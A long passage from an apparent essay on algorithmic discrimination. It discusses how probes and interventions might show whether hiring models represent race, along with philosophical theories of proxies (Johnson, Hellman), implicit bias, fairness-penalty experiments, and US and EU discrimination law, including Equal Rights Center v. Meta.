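If a probe trained on names fails to detect stated race, its direction may stand only for a kind of name, or the model may store stated race along a different direction and use both in the same way. Researchers could test this by training a second probe on statements of race and then doing an interchange intervention. They would copy the state along the second direction from a prompt in which the applicant states her race into one that gives only a name. If the output changes as it would after a name swap, the later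 layers use both kinds of information in the same way.

Researchers can also copy the name direction's value from Lakesha's state into Connor's, then ask the model about the applicant's race, what the parents earn and where the applicant grew up. If only the answer about race changes, the direction probably stands for race. If all the answers change, the direction may stand for a mixture of race, class and region, or later layers may have inferred class and region from race.

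These experiments can rule out many candidates for what the state stands for. But a state that behaved as the race column predicts could still stand for a person's membership in a group, for whether most readers would *take* the person to be a member, or for evidence of membership in the file. Choosing between these requires a theory of content.

### Johnson's theory of proxies

The same difficulty arises for the features that go into a program. In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson described the Proxy Problem. If programmers remove race from the data, the program can use postcodes instead, with similar discriminatory effects. In *The Hard Proxy Problem*, Johnson (2024) takes up the conceptual question behind this. She asks what would make it true that an algorithm that receives only postcodes is sorting people by race as well as by postcode.

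In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025) quotes a condition for when a feature is a proxy for a protected class. It is a proxy when a decision-maker's use of it picks out certain individuals "in virtue of a causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination" against members of that class. On this account, discrimination against the group has to explain why the algorithm selects the people it does.

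In a hypothetical city, banks decades ago refused to lend to Black families and listed the districts where those families lived as bad risks. Later lenders copied the list without knowing where it came from. Investment dried up and houses lost value, so people with postcodes in those districts now default more often, and a new algorithm learns to reject them. On Johnson's theory, the postcode is a proxy for race because these rejections trace back to the banks' refusal to lend to Black families, even though nobody who built the algorithm had race in mind.

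This remains true even if the districts' racial mix has changed and now matches the rest of the city. Johnson does not require any present correlation between the proxy and the group, and she regards the usual focus on correlation as a "red herring". Correlation is also not enough to make a feature a proxy. A shop that advertises Lunar New Year decorations to people with Chinese surnames uses a feature that correlates strongly with ethnicity, but no act of discrimination explains why those surnames pick out likely customers.

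The paper's subtitle, *Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional*, plays on two senses of "intentional". The word usually means deliberate, but in philosophy it also means being *about* something, as a belief or a map is. Johnson holds that a feature can be about race without anybody meaning to use it that way.

Johnson's theory borrows from accounts in which history determines content. Ostertag (2025) observes that since Saul Kripke's 1980 work, many have thought that what a word refers to must depend partly on facts outside the speaker. When someone says "Nixon resigned in disgrace", causal and historical facts make the sentence about Nixon. Teleosemantic theories also rely on history. According to YFile, York University's news site, Johnson presented her view in a talk as *anti-individualist*, meaning that content depends on more than the individual system.

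The relevant history is different, however. A teleosemanticist would examine why training kept h2 to determine what it stands for, whereas Johnson would examine why the feature picks out these people in the first place. Suppose a second city had the same map, residents and default rates, but the pattern there arose without any discrimination. On Johnson's account, the same algorithm, with the same weights and internal states, would be using a proxy for race in the first city but not in the second. No probe or intervention could detect the difference, so an auditor would need evidence about how the pattern arose in each city.

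Johnson describes two ways an algorithm can reason with proxies. Either the proxy is "meaningfully about" the protected class, or the algorithm explicitly represents the class, in which case proxy discrimination is just ordinary discrimination. On this account, it matters less that what h2 stands for is indeterminate. If h2 stands for membership of G, the screener penalises membership directly, and if it stands for a kind of name, the penalty may still be about G, depending on how the penalty arose.

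Families choose names, so the link between a name and a group need not begin with discrimination, but a penalty for having that name can. In an earlier paper, Johnson describes how St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program written after careful study of how its staff made their choices. An inquiry reported in 1988 that the program unfairly rejected women and people with names that did not sound European. If the staff's discrimination explains why the program rejected those people, the names were proxies on Johnson's theory, whatever the program's variables stood for.

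It is difficult to say where the chain should stop. Discrimination by schools and employers affects people's grades, incomes and gaps in employment, so the chain can reach almost any feature that a bank or employer uses. In the toy screener, it could reach h1, the measure of qualifications. If a theory counts h1 as also being about G, it no longer separates suspicious features from ordinary ones, unless it also requires discrimination to explain a large share of the selection. The city whose districts have changed is another difficulty. The algorithm now rejects Black and white residents in proportion to their numbers in the city, and it is not obvious that the white residents were refused loans because of race.

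### Rival accounts and two test cases

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that a programmer would find it hard to delete every racial proxy from the data, because it is far from obvious what a racial proxy is. Hellman sorts the existing answers into three families, based on whether they rely on statistics, on explanation by past injustice, or on intentions, and compares them using two cases.

In *Facebook Group*, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, and its algorithm instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In *Unintentional Redlining*, a bank's algorithm has no information about race but uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan, so it disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers.

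Under the simplest statistical account, anything strongly correlated with a trait is a proxy for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that this requires deciding which correlation matters. For example, nearly all graduates of women's colleges are women, but most women did not attend one.

Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a more selective account. As Hellman presents it, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome *only* because it correlates with the protected attribute. Suppose 30% of people with the mutation make an early claim, as do 5% of other people, whether or not they have joined the Facebook group. If 80% of the group's members have the mutation, 25% of them will claim, so membership is a useful predictor. But once the insurer knows who has the mutation, membership adds nothing:

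Pr(claim | mutation, membership) = Pr(claim | mutation)

Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic information. Postcodes are not a proxy for race in this sense, because they also correlate with wealth and income. Among borrowers of the same race, those in richer postcodes are still more likely to repay.

Prince and Schwarcz use a looser definition, which requires that the feature's usefulness derive at least in part from its disproportionate harm to the protected group. The postcode could meet that requirement, so Hellman's counterexample works better against the strict version than against theirs. They also stress that a firm can discriminate by proxy unwittingly, when it knows only that a neutral-looking practice produces good results.

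The strict test gives a strange result for the toy screener. If the screener learned from recruiters who met every applicant and marked down members of G, names predict the recruiters' decisions only through membership, so the name is a proxy. If the recruiters saw only résumés and marked down certain names, the name predicts the decision even among members of G, because members with other names escaped the penalty. The strict test then implies that the name is not a proxy, even though rejecting every applicant named Lakesha is clearly racial discrimination.

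*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) raises another objection, that the test depends on what the algorithm predicts. A postcode could be a proxy for race when a bank predicts repayment but not when a courier predicts delivery times, even though its relation to race is the same in both cases. The paper also distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features jointly linked to a group. An internal direction in a neural network would usually be a complex proxy, because it combines many details of the input.

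Accounts based on past injustice, including Johnson's, handle postcodes well, unlike the strict statistical test, because housing segregation helps explain why postcodes correlate with race. But these accounts probably fail to count membership in the Facebook group as a proxy for genetic disease. Patients and their families might join such groups for comfort even in a society that had never mistreated people with genetic diseases.

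On the third kind of account, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it in order to select for or against a group. American constitutional law treats proxies in roughly this way. Neither of Hellman's cases contains a proxy on this account, because nobody chose the feature for that purpose.

| Account | Facebook group | Postcode in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical, strict version | Proxy | Not a proxy |
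| Past injustice | Probably not a proxy | Proxy |
| Intention | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

Hellman thinks that all three describe real uses of the word, and that no further fact about proxies shows which is correct. She thinks people want to know whether they should *treat* a decision based on the neutral feature as if it were based on the protected one. She compares this with voting by proxy. A club's rules might let its president choose who votes on behalf of an absent member and call that person a proxy, but given what voting is for, the member should choose. Likewise, what should count as a proxy for race depends on what discrimination is and why race is protected.

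Hellman illustrates the disagreement about discrimination with an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects considering race but unconsciously perceives a Black candidate, Jamal, as less qualified. Jack has discriminated on the basis of race if it is enough that Jamal's race caused the worse treatment, but not if race must be Jack's own reason. Hellman takes this distinction between reasons and causes from the philosopher Lily Hu. On the reasons view, machine-learning systems almost never use proxies, since they have no reasons of their own. Hellman leaves open whether some processes inside an algorithm are enough like acting for a reason to count. An internal state that represents race and drives the output would be an obvious candidate.

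She herself thinks that causes are what matter, and that traits such as race are protected because treating people differently based on those traits tends to demean them. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, conveys much the same message as marking down women, so she counts Wellesley as a proxy for sex. She considers postcodes a closer case. She does not count an admissions preference for students whose parents lack degrees as a proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to admit more Black and Latino students.

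Hellman also criticises how Johnson reaches her theory. Johnson treats the feeling that a case is morally dubious as a fallible sign that the feature is connected to the protected class. Hellman replies that such feelings may instead concern how the feature ought to be treated, so the theory may not describe what proxies are about. This seems right as a criticism of the method. It also suggests that an auditor can conclude that h2 stands for a kind of name and still treat the penalty as racial discrimination.

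### If race is a social position

All of these accounts, and the experiments with Lakesha and Connor, treat race as separate from class, region and names. Many scholars disagree. Alex Hanna and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers on algorithmic fairness wrongly treat race as a fixed attribute of individuals, when it is a product of institutions and of relations between people. The same person may identify with one group, appear to strangers to belong to another, and have ancestors from a third. A dataset with one column for race can record only one of these.

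Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a related argument about sex in the same year. In a causal model, an arrow from sex to a student's choice of subject implies that sex is a separate trait that produces social effects. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society. If so, a modeler cannot change a person's sex while holding all these effects fixed, because some of them are part of what is being changed. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) uses the term *modularity* for the requirement that one cause can be isolated from another, and notes that some scholars conclude that attempts to model discrimination causally are misguided.

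Hu has since defended what she calls a "thick constructivist" account of race. Hellman quotes her as holding that some correlations that machine learning uncovers "disclose social facts that define the category 'Black'". Suppose experiments show that h2 follows a mixture of name, neighbourhood, schooling and class. On Hu's account, being Black in the society concerned may partly consist in such a mixture, so h2 may follow race rather well, whereas on the usual view the same result shows that h2 does not stand for race.

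The state h2 could therefore stand for any of several things, and which one it stands for determines what counts as an error. Suppose an applicant named Lakesha regards herself as white, and everyone who meets her sees her as white. Then h2 = 1 is a mistake if h2 stands for how applicants identify themselves, but correct if it stands for how a recruiter who sees only the name would classify them. The second interpretation is especially plausible for a system trained on recruiters' decisions. It also fits a proposal mentioned in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that the perception of race, not race itself, causes worse treatment.

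Hellman avoids part of this dispute with the example of an employer who refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair. Whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of being disabled, the employer has discriminated on the basis of disability. This reasoning helps a court or an auditor judge a decision, but it doesn't help a researcher determine what an internal state represents.

### Whether the labels already decide the matter

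A probe can predict only the categories in its training data. If every person in the data is labeled "Black" or "White", the probe will assign one of those labels to everyone, including people whom neither fits. A gender probe trained on two labels does the same to non-binary people. Researchers may then report that the model represents race or gender as a binary, when the binary came from their own labels.

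The labels determine which hypothesis the researcher tests, but they do not guarantee that the probe will succeed. On the Othello network, for example, probes did much worse with the labels "black" and "white" than with "current player" and "opponent". Researchers could similarly label the same applicants by self-identified race, by how strangers classify them, by class and by region, and compare the probes' scores. The scores may show which label the states follow most closely, but if the labels nearly always agree, the scores will be too similar to tell.

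Defenders of coarse labels can also reply that a social kind may be real even if people created it and its boundaries are vague. A recession is a pattern in millions of purchases and layoffs, and economists disagree about when one begins, but it still puts people out of work. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* develops a similar reply by treating race as a high-level abstraction of lower-level features, so that a claim about race summarises many claims about features such as names, neighbourhoods and appearance.

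Causal abstraction, the idea behind interchange interventions, also suggests a way to test whether "race" is a good summary of what a particular model responds to. Suppose a résumé can signal membership of racial group G through a name, a college or an address. If any one of these signals lowers the score by 0.3 and adding others makes no further difference, then the single variable "the résumé signals G" explains the model's behaviour, even though the signals are of different kinds. If the name lowers the score by 0.3, the address lowers it by 0.1 and the college raises it by 0.2, then the effect of race depends on which signal changed, and labelling the probe "G" would be misleading.

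The evidence so far differs between models. The edits by Karvonen and Marks worked on both names and colleges, which suggests that the larger models treat these signals at least partly alike. In Nguyen and Tan's admissions task, the small model Gemma 2B favoured White applicants when only their names indicated race but disfavoured them when the prompt stated it. Gemma may have one state for race that its later layers use differently when the prompt states race, or it may have separate states for names and for stated race. In either case, measuring the effect of race on its decisions using only names would have given the wrong direction for applicants whose race was stated.

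## Influence without a representation, and what discrimination law asks

Changing an applicant's name changed some of Gemma 2B's decisions, although the model may have no single state that stands for race. A system may or may not represent an attribute, and the attribute may or may not influence a particular output, so there are four combinations:

| | The attribute influences the output | It does not |
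|---|---|---|
| The system represents the attribute | A screener learned from recruiters who met every applicant and marked down members of G | A language model keeps track of an applicant's gender to choose "he" or "she" in a summary, but its hiring decision is the same for either |
| The system does not represent it | A program favours applicants who resemble past employees, few of whom belonged to G | A program chooses whom to interview by lottery |

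The language model in the table does use its state for gender, but in a different task. On theories that require a state to have a consumer, a representation must affect something the system does, but not necessarily the decision an auditor is examining.

The program that favours people who resemble past employees is the disputed case, because people often assume that a biased system must contain a biased belief or something like one.

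### A bias that no state stores

In 2020 Johnson argued that a bias can lie in the way a system processes its states, even if none of those states represents the bias. One example is a program that predicts whether people are good or bad with computers. A programmer gives it the ages of many people, each labelled "good" or "bad". To classify someone new, the program finds the five people closest in age and takes a majority vote of their labels. If the new person is 70, the five closest are 66, 68, 71, 73 and 75, and four of those five are labelled "bad", the program labels the new person "bad" too.

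Across many cases, the program behaves as if it followed the rule that elderly people are bad with computers, but its code contains no such rule. The code only measures distances and counts votes, and the same code could tell skis from snowboards by their length and width. Johnson calls this kind of bias *truly implicit*.

People may have such biases too. In another of Johnson's examples, two academics each try to help their elderly colleague Jan join a video call. One explains that elderly people are bad with computers. The other says they are as good with computers as anyone else, and cannot explain why she offered. She may unconsciously believe the stereotype, or she may only be comparing Jan with people she has met. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) compares this with a chess player who thinks about each move and is surprised when an opponent complains that the player always brings the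 queen out early. Johnson's dissertation, *Cognition and the Structure of Bias*, similarly attributes the bias of an automated admissions program to "patterns in how informational states are organized".

The computer-skills program has no state for the stereotype, but it does have one for each person's age, and the best reply for those who think that bias must be represented starts from that fact. Johnson (2024), in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, defines a social bias partly by its inputs, which typically identify someone as a member of a social group. A defender of representation can therefore concede that the stereotype need not be stored but insist that group membership must be. For race and gender, this is the more important of the two claims because it implies that a biased network contains a state that an auditor could find.

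Some of Johnson's examples lack even that state. A third academic never thinks about Jan's age, but knows that Jan trusts Fox News, which has mostly older viewers, and concludes that Jan is bad with computers. In *Varieties of Bias*, an evaluator called Dr. R judges applicants to a mathematics program only by their test scores and avoids any information about gender. Johnson thinks this could still be a gender bias if, for example, women score lower because they have less access to test preparation. The defender can answer that Dr. R's method has an unfair effect but that Dr. R is not biased. Since both sides agree about what Dr. R's mind contains, their remaining disagreement is about what to call a bias.

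A defender could also say that the labelled examples jointly represent the stereotype, much as a table of house sales can show that prices fell without containing that sentence. This reply is weaker because, if any arrangement that produces stereotyped answers counts as representing the stereotype, the claim that bias must be represented is true by definition and gives no information about how a system works.

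The philosopher Thomas Kelly has replied to a different claim of Johnson's, that biases exist to select one conclusion when the evidence fits several. He argues in *In Defense of Bias* that many typical biases are not best understood this way.

If no state stores the stereotype, engineers cannot remove the bias by deleting a state. They have to change the training data, for example by adding data on people who do not fit the stereotype, as Johnson suggests.

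### A thousand small weights

Johnson thinks deep neural networks are unlikely to contain anything close to an explicit stereotype. It is harder to say whether a network could treat groups differently without representing who belongs to them.

Suppose a screener's last internal state contains a thousand numbers besides h1. Each is 1 if the résumé has some small detail, such as a sport, a phrase or a way of writing dates, and 0 if not. Each detail appears in 52% of the résumés from members of G and 48% of the others, independently of the other details. The screener subtracts 0.0075 from the score for each detail present. Résumés from members of G contain 520 of these details on average and the others contain 480, so members score 0.3 lower on average even if both groups are equally qualified.

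A single detail is almost useless for guessing who belongs to G, but a linear probe that counts the details and guesses "G" when there are more than 500 is right about 90% of the time. Ablating the direction along which the count varies would close the whole gap. An auditor's probe and intervention would both succeed, just as they would on a screener that had one state for membership.

On a teleosemantic theory, what the thousand numbers represent depends on why training kept their weights, as it did for h2. If the recruiters slightly disliked each detail, an outsider with 520 details has 520 things the recruiters disliked, and the system has not mistaken the outsider for a member of G. If the recruiters instead met the applicants and marked down members of G, the numbers could together represent membership in G.

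To help decide whether a network represents membership in G, an auditor can add a plain statement to the résumé that the applicant belongs to G. A network with a general state for membership should respond to the statement, and the small details should matter less once membership is certain. The screener with a thousand numbers would not respond to the statement and would still subtract 0.0075 for each detail, which is a good reason to deny that it represents membership, whatever its history. Real networks may fall between these two cases, like the language models in which Hu, Li and Gao found race spread over many narrower units.

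### What "influenced by" can mean

If the name is one of the thousand details, changing it alters the score by only 0.0075, yet the groups' averages differ by 0.3. Whether membership of G influenced the scores depends on what "influenced" means:

- **A difference in this person's outcome.** The applicant would have received a different score or decision if the résumé had suggested another group. A name-swap test measures this for the cue that it changes.
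- **A difference in rates.** The system selects members of one group more often than members of another. An auditor measures this by comparing the groups' results, without changing any input or state.
- **A masked contribution.** The attribute pushes the output one way while something else pushes it back. An auditor can detect this by changing an internal state or by using mediation analysis.

Three earlier versions of the toy screener show that each test can miss what another finds:

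| Screener | Name swap | Average scores of the groups | Setting h2 to 0 for applicants with a typical name |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = −0.3, but members of G are better qualified by 0.21 | Changes the score by 0.3 | Equal | Raises the score by 0.3 |
| *b* = 0, but h1 is lower for gaps in employment, which members of G have more often | No change | Different | No change |
| *b* = 0.3, but the upstream part lowers h1 by 0.3 for a typical name | No change | Equal if the groups are equally qualified | Lowers the score by 0.3 |

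A probe measures none of these kinds of influence.

A masked contribution harms nobody while the two effects cancel, but it can matter later. If engineers retrain the upstream part of the last screener so that it no longer lowers h1, applicants with a typical name will gain 0.3. The hiring experiment by Fuentes and Mueller was too small to establish such a hidden effect.

### Networks trained to equalise results

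Removing a difference in rates can create a difference in how a system treats individuals. *Demographic parity* means that a system gives positive decisions to the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G) = P(Ŷ = 1 | not G)

Engineers can train a network towards this goal by adding a penalty to its usual measure of error. One such penalty is λ times the squared difference between the groups' average outputs, where a larger λ puts more weight on equality. The network could reduce this penalty by discarding information about the group, or by detecting the group and adjusting its members' scores.

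In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues tested which of these happens. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "male", "young", "smiling" and "attractive". From nine labels they formed 72 pairs, each with one label for the network to predict and another as the protected attribute. For each pair they trained networks with twelve values of λ, then trained a linear probe to read the protected attribute from the last internal state.

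In 71 of the 72 pairs, the attribute tended to become easier to read as λ increased, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. When the networks predicted "attractive" and the penalty concerned gender, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

The toy screener shows why this can happen. Suppose *b* = 0 and members of G score 0.21 lower on h1 on average. Any change that closes this gap lowers the penalty. Raising *b* to 0.3 closes it by adding 0.21 more to G's average score than to the other group's. Training now favors keeping h2, which the network could previously have discarded. People outside G with a typical name also get the bonus, while the 20% of G's members without such a name do not.

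To find out whether the real networks were adjusting scores in this way, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that did so openly. It had two outputs, f for the task and g for the protected attribute, which they combined into a single score:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

Both outputs are weighted sums of the same internal state, so their weights can be merged. The merged network has the same architecture as an ordinary one, so its layout doesn't reveal the adjustment. On the "attractive" task, the combination matched the decisions of the networks trained with the penalty about as closely as versions of those networks retrained from a different random start.

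The team then replaced each person's value of g with the median for the other gender. For the networks closest to parity, up to 30% of the decisions changed, compared with about 7% when the team only retrained the network. When the task was to predict smiling, the penalty had reduced the gap only slightly and few decisions changed, so the team could not tell whether the network was adjusting scores by gender. Even where many decisions changed, the team could not say that gender had changed any particular person's decision, because retraining alone might have changed it.

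This is good evidence that equalising results can lead a network to treat people differently by gender. The team swapped the gender value in their reconstruction, which is a less direct test than intervening on the networks themselves. Lohaus and colleagues also do not expect the finding to hold for methods that train a network to remove the attribute from its internal state.

This result complicates the use of probes to detect unfairness. Stronger encoding of demographic attributes was associated with smaller gaps between groups in the rate of positive decisions in these photograph networks, but with larger gaps between groups in the X-ray networks that Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained.

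### Disparate treatment and direct discrimination

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage. The corresponding terms in Europe are *direct* and *indirect discrimination*. An employer can justify a practice that has a disparate impact, for example by showing that a test is needed for the job, but disparate treatment is much harder to justify.

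A claim of disparate impact usually starts from a difference in rates. Disparate treatment concerns the reason for a decision, so evidence about an individual's outcome or a network's internal states seems more relevant to it.

Lohaus and colleagues argue that networks trained to equalise results probably break American law in many settings. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the main federal law on discrimination at work, bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes, even to help a disadvantaged group. In the toy screener, giving applicants with a typical name a bonus of 0.3 when the pass mark is 0.6 has the same effect as lowering their pass mark to 0.3.

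Lohaus and colleagues argue that disparate treatment can rest on an inferred gender as well as a recorded one, that their two-output network plainly adjusts scores by inferred gender, and that the other networks behave the same way. A defendant would probably challenge the last step, which assumes that a court would judge a network by its overall pattern of decisions. Lohaus and colleagues want legal reform to allow such methods.

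The argument does not obviously apply to the midpoint edit that Karvonen and Marks used on language models. That edit gives every applicant the same value along the race direction, so it sets no separate pass mark for any group, although finding the direction required information about race.

European law is broader in one respect. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, explain that direct discrimination in the European Union requires no intent, and that a defendant generally cannot justify it. In 2011, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps predict claims.

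### Proxy capacity and proxy use

A decision can be directly discriminatory in EU law even if it never mentions a protected attribute. The Court of Justice has held that rejecting someone for being pregnant is direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is "inextricably linked" to sex. Weerts and colleagues propose two steps for identifying such cases in algorithms, using terms from the computer scientist Michael Tschantz. The first is to check for *proxy capacity*, which means that a criterion in the model is inextricably linked to the attribute. The second is to check for *proxy use*, which means that the model applies the criterion and somebody is treated worse as a result.

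These steps resemble Harding's criteria of information and use, but proxy capacity requires a different relationship from the one a probe usually measures. British courts require an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool admitted people free once they reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, and it was direct discrimination even though most men were unaffected.

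In the toy screener, a probe that uses the name is 85% accurate, but the name fails the British test because 5 of the 45 applicants who have it are outsiders. If another detail appeared on the résumés of 5 of the 50 members of G and nobody else, a probe that used it would be only 55% accurate, but a penalty for it would meet the test.

Weerts and colleagues found a similar pattern in a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 American census. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the householder was only 0.271. Yet the people listed as "husband" were 19,715 men and one woman. The measure averages over all categories, so it can be low even when one category predicts sex almost perfectly.

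Even an exact statistical link may not satisfy a court. All 23 people from Laos in the dataset were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but Weerts and colleagues doubt a court would treat being from Laos as inextricably linked to race. They think courts look for a criterion that would not have applied to the person *but for* the protected attribute. The Court of Justice has held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. Still, the Court seems to accept a looser link than British judges, since it has said a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief may be direct discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons.

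Several criteria can together form a proxy even if none does alone. For example, if a school admitted only boys until a certain year, attendance and age together may pick out only men. An internal direction in a network combines many more details, and Weerts and colleagues say it remains to be seen how complex a proxy courts will consider.

Proxy use is closer to what an intervention measures. The criterion must have had a significant influence on the worse treatment, but it need not be the main cause. Since a claimant has to show a worse outcome, the useful measurement is again the change in the person's own score.

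However, a decision that would have been different for someone of another sex was not necessarily made because of sex. Weerts and colleagues imagine a woman who works at a women-only gym and is dismissed for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She had access to the room only because she is a woman, but she was dismissed for the theft. Similarly, changing a network's internal state for gender might change its decision through a long chain of other states, and a court could regard gender as part of the background rather than the reason for the decision.

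Changing only the proxy is also difficult in photographs and text. A map of the pixels that most affect a decision may highlight a face without showing whether skin colour or another facial feature matters. To find out, the auditor would need pictures that differ only in skin colour. Editing the network's internal state could provide a similar comparison if the edit leaves other properties unchanged. Testing whether a résumé screener penalises the word "women's" is easier.

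Neither step requires a theory of content, and a claim can survive a wrong classification. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act, for example, covers discrimination based on "actual or perceived" race. If a screener marks down someone outside G because it wrongly represents them as a member, that person may have a claim under such a law.

### Where the law requires intent

Under American constitutional law, a rule that does not mention a protected attribute counts as discrimination only if whoever adopted it intended to discriminate. Hellman discusses *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 case about a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs when nearly all veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the legislature had not adopted it to disadvantage women, although the effect on women was easy to foresee.

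Finding a race direction in a hiring model would not prove a discriminatory purpose, because training could have produced the direction without anyone wanting it or knowing about it. The finding could disprove an employer's statement that the model had no information about race. If intervening on the direction also changed the model's decisions, that would be evidence that the model used this information. Company records showing that engineers had found the direction and released the model anyway would be evidence of knowledge, but under *Feeney*, knowing about a harmful effect is different from seeking it.

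The photograph networks show that a network's states don't always reflect its makers' intentions. The designers of the two-output network deliberately chose how much to adjust scores by gender. Engineers who use the penalty choose only to equalise results, and may not realise that the network will recognise gender to do it. The two networks can make nearly the same decisions, so an auditor would need emails, design documents or testimony to find out what the makers of each intended.

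The absence of an internal state representing race would not disprove an employer's intent to discriminate. An employer could choose postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants and put them into a simple formula that doesn't represent race.

In a July 2025 memorandum quoted by Hellman, Attorney General Pam Bondi warned federally funded organisations that neutral criteria acting as proxies are unlawful if "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics. This standard concerns the intentions of the people who choose and apply the criteria, so it leaves open what a network's internal states could prove.

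A court ruling from the same month concerns an algorithm but relies on allegations about its results. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta over advertisements for colleges on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the Center alleges that Meta can infer users' race from their data, and that its system disproportionately shows for-profit colleges' advertisements to Black users and public colleges' advertisements to white users. The Center claims this happens "wholly or partially" because of users' race or proxies for it.

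The judge called this an "archetypal" allegation of discrimination and let the case proceed. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports that the court found that the Center had adequately alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, also describes research by a Princeton team that measured who received such advertisements when the advertiser's own targeting was neutral. At this stage the court had to assume that the Center's factual allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Meta's system infers race, or whether any internal state representing race affects which advertisements people receive.
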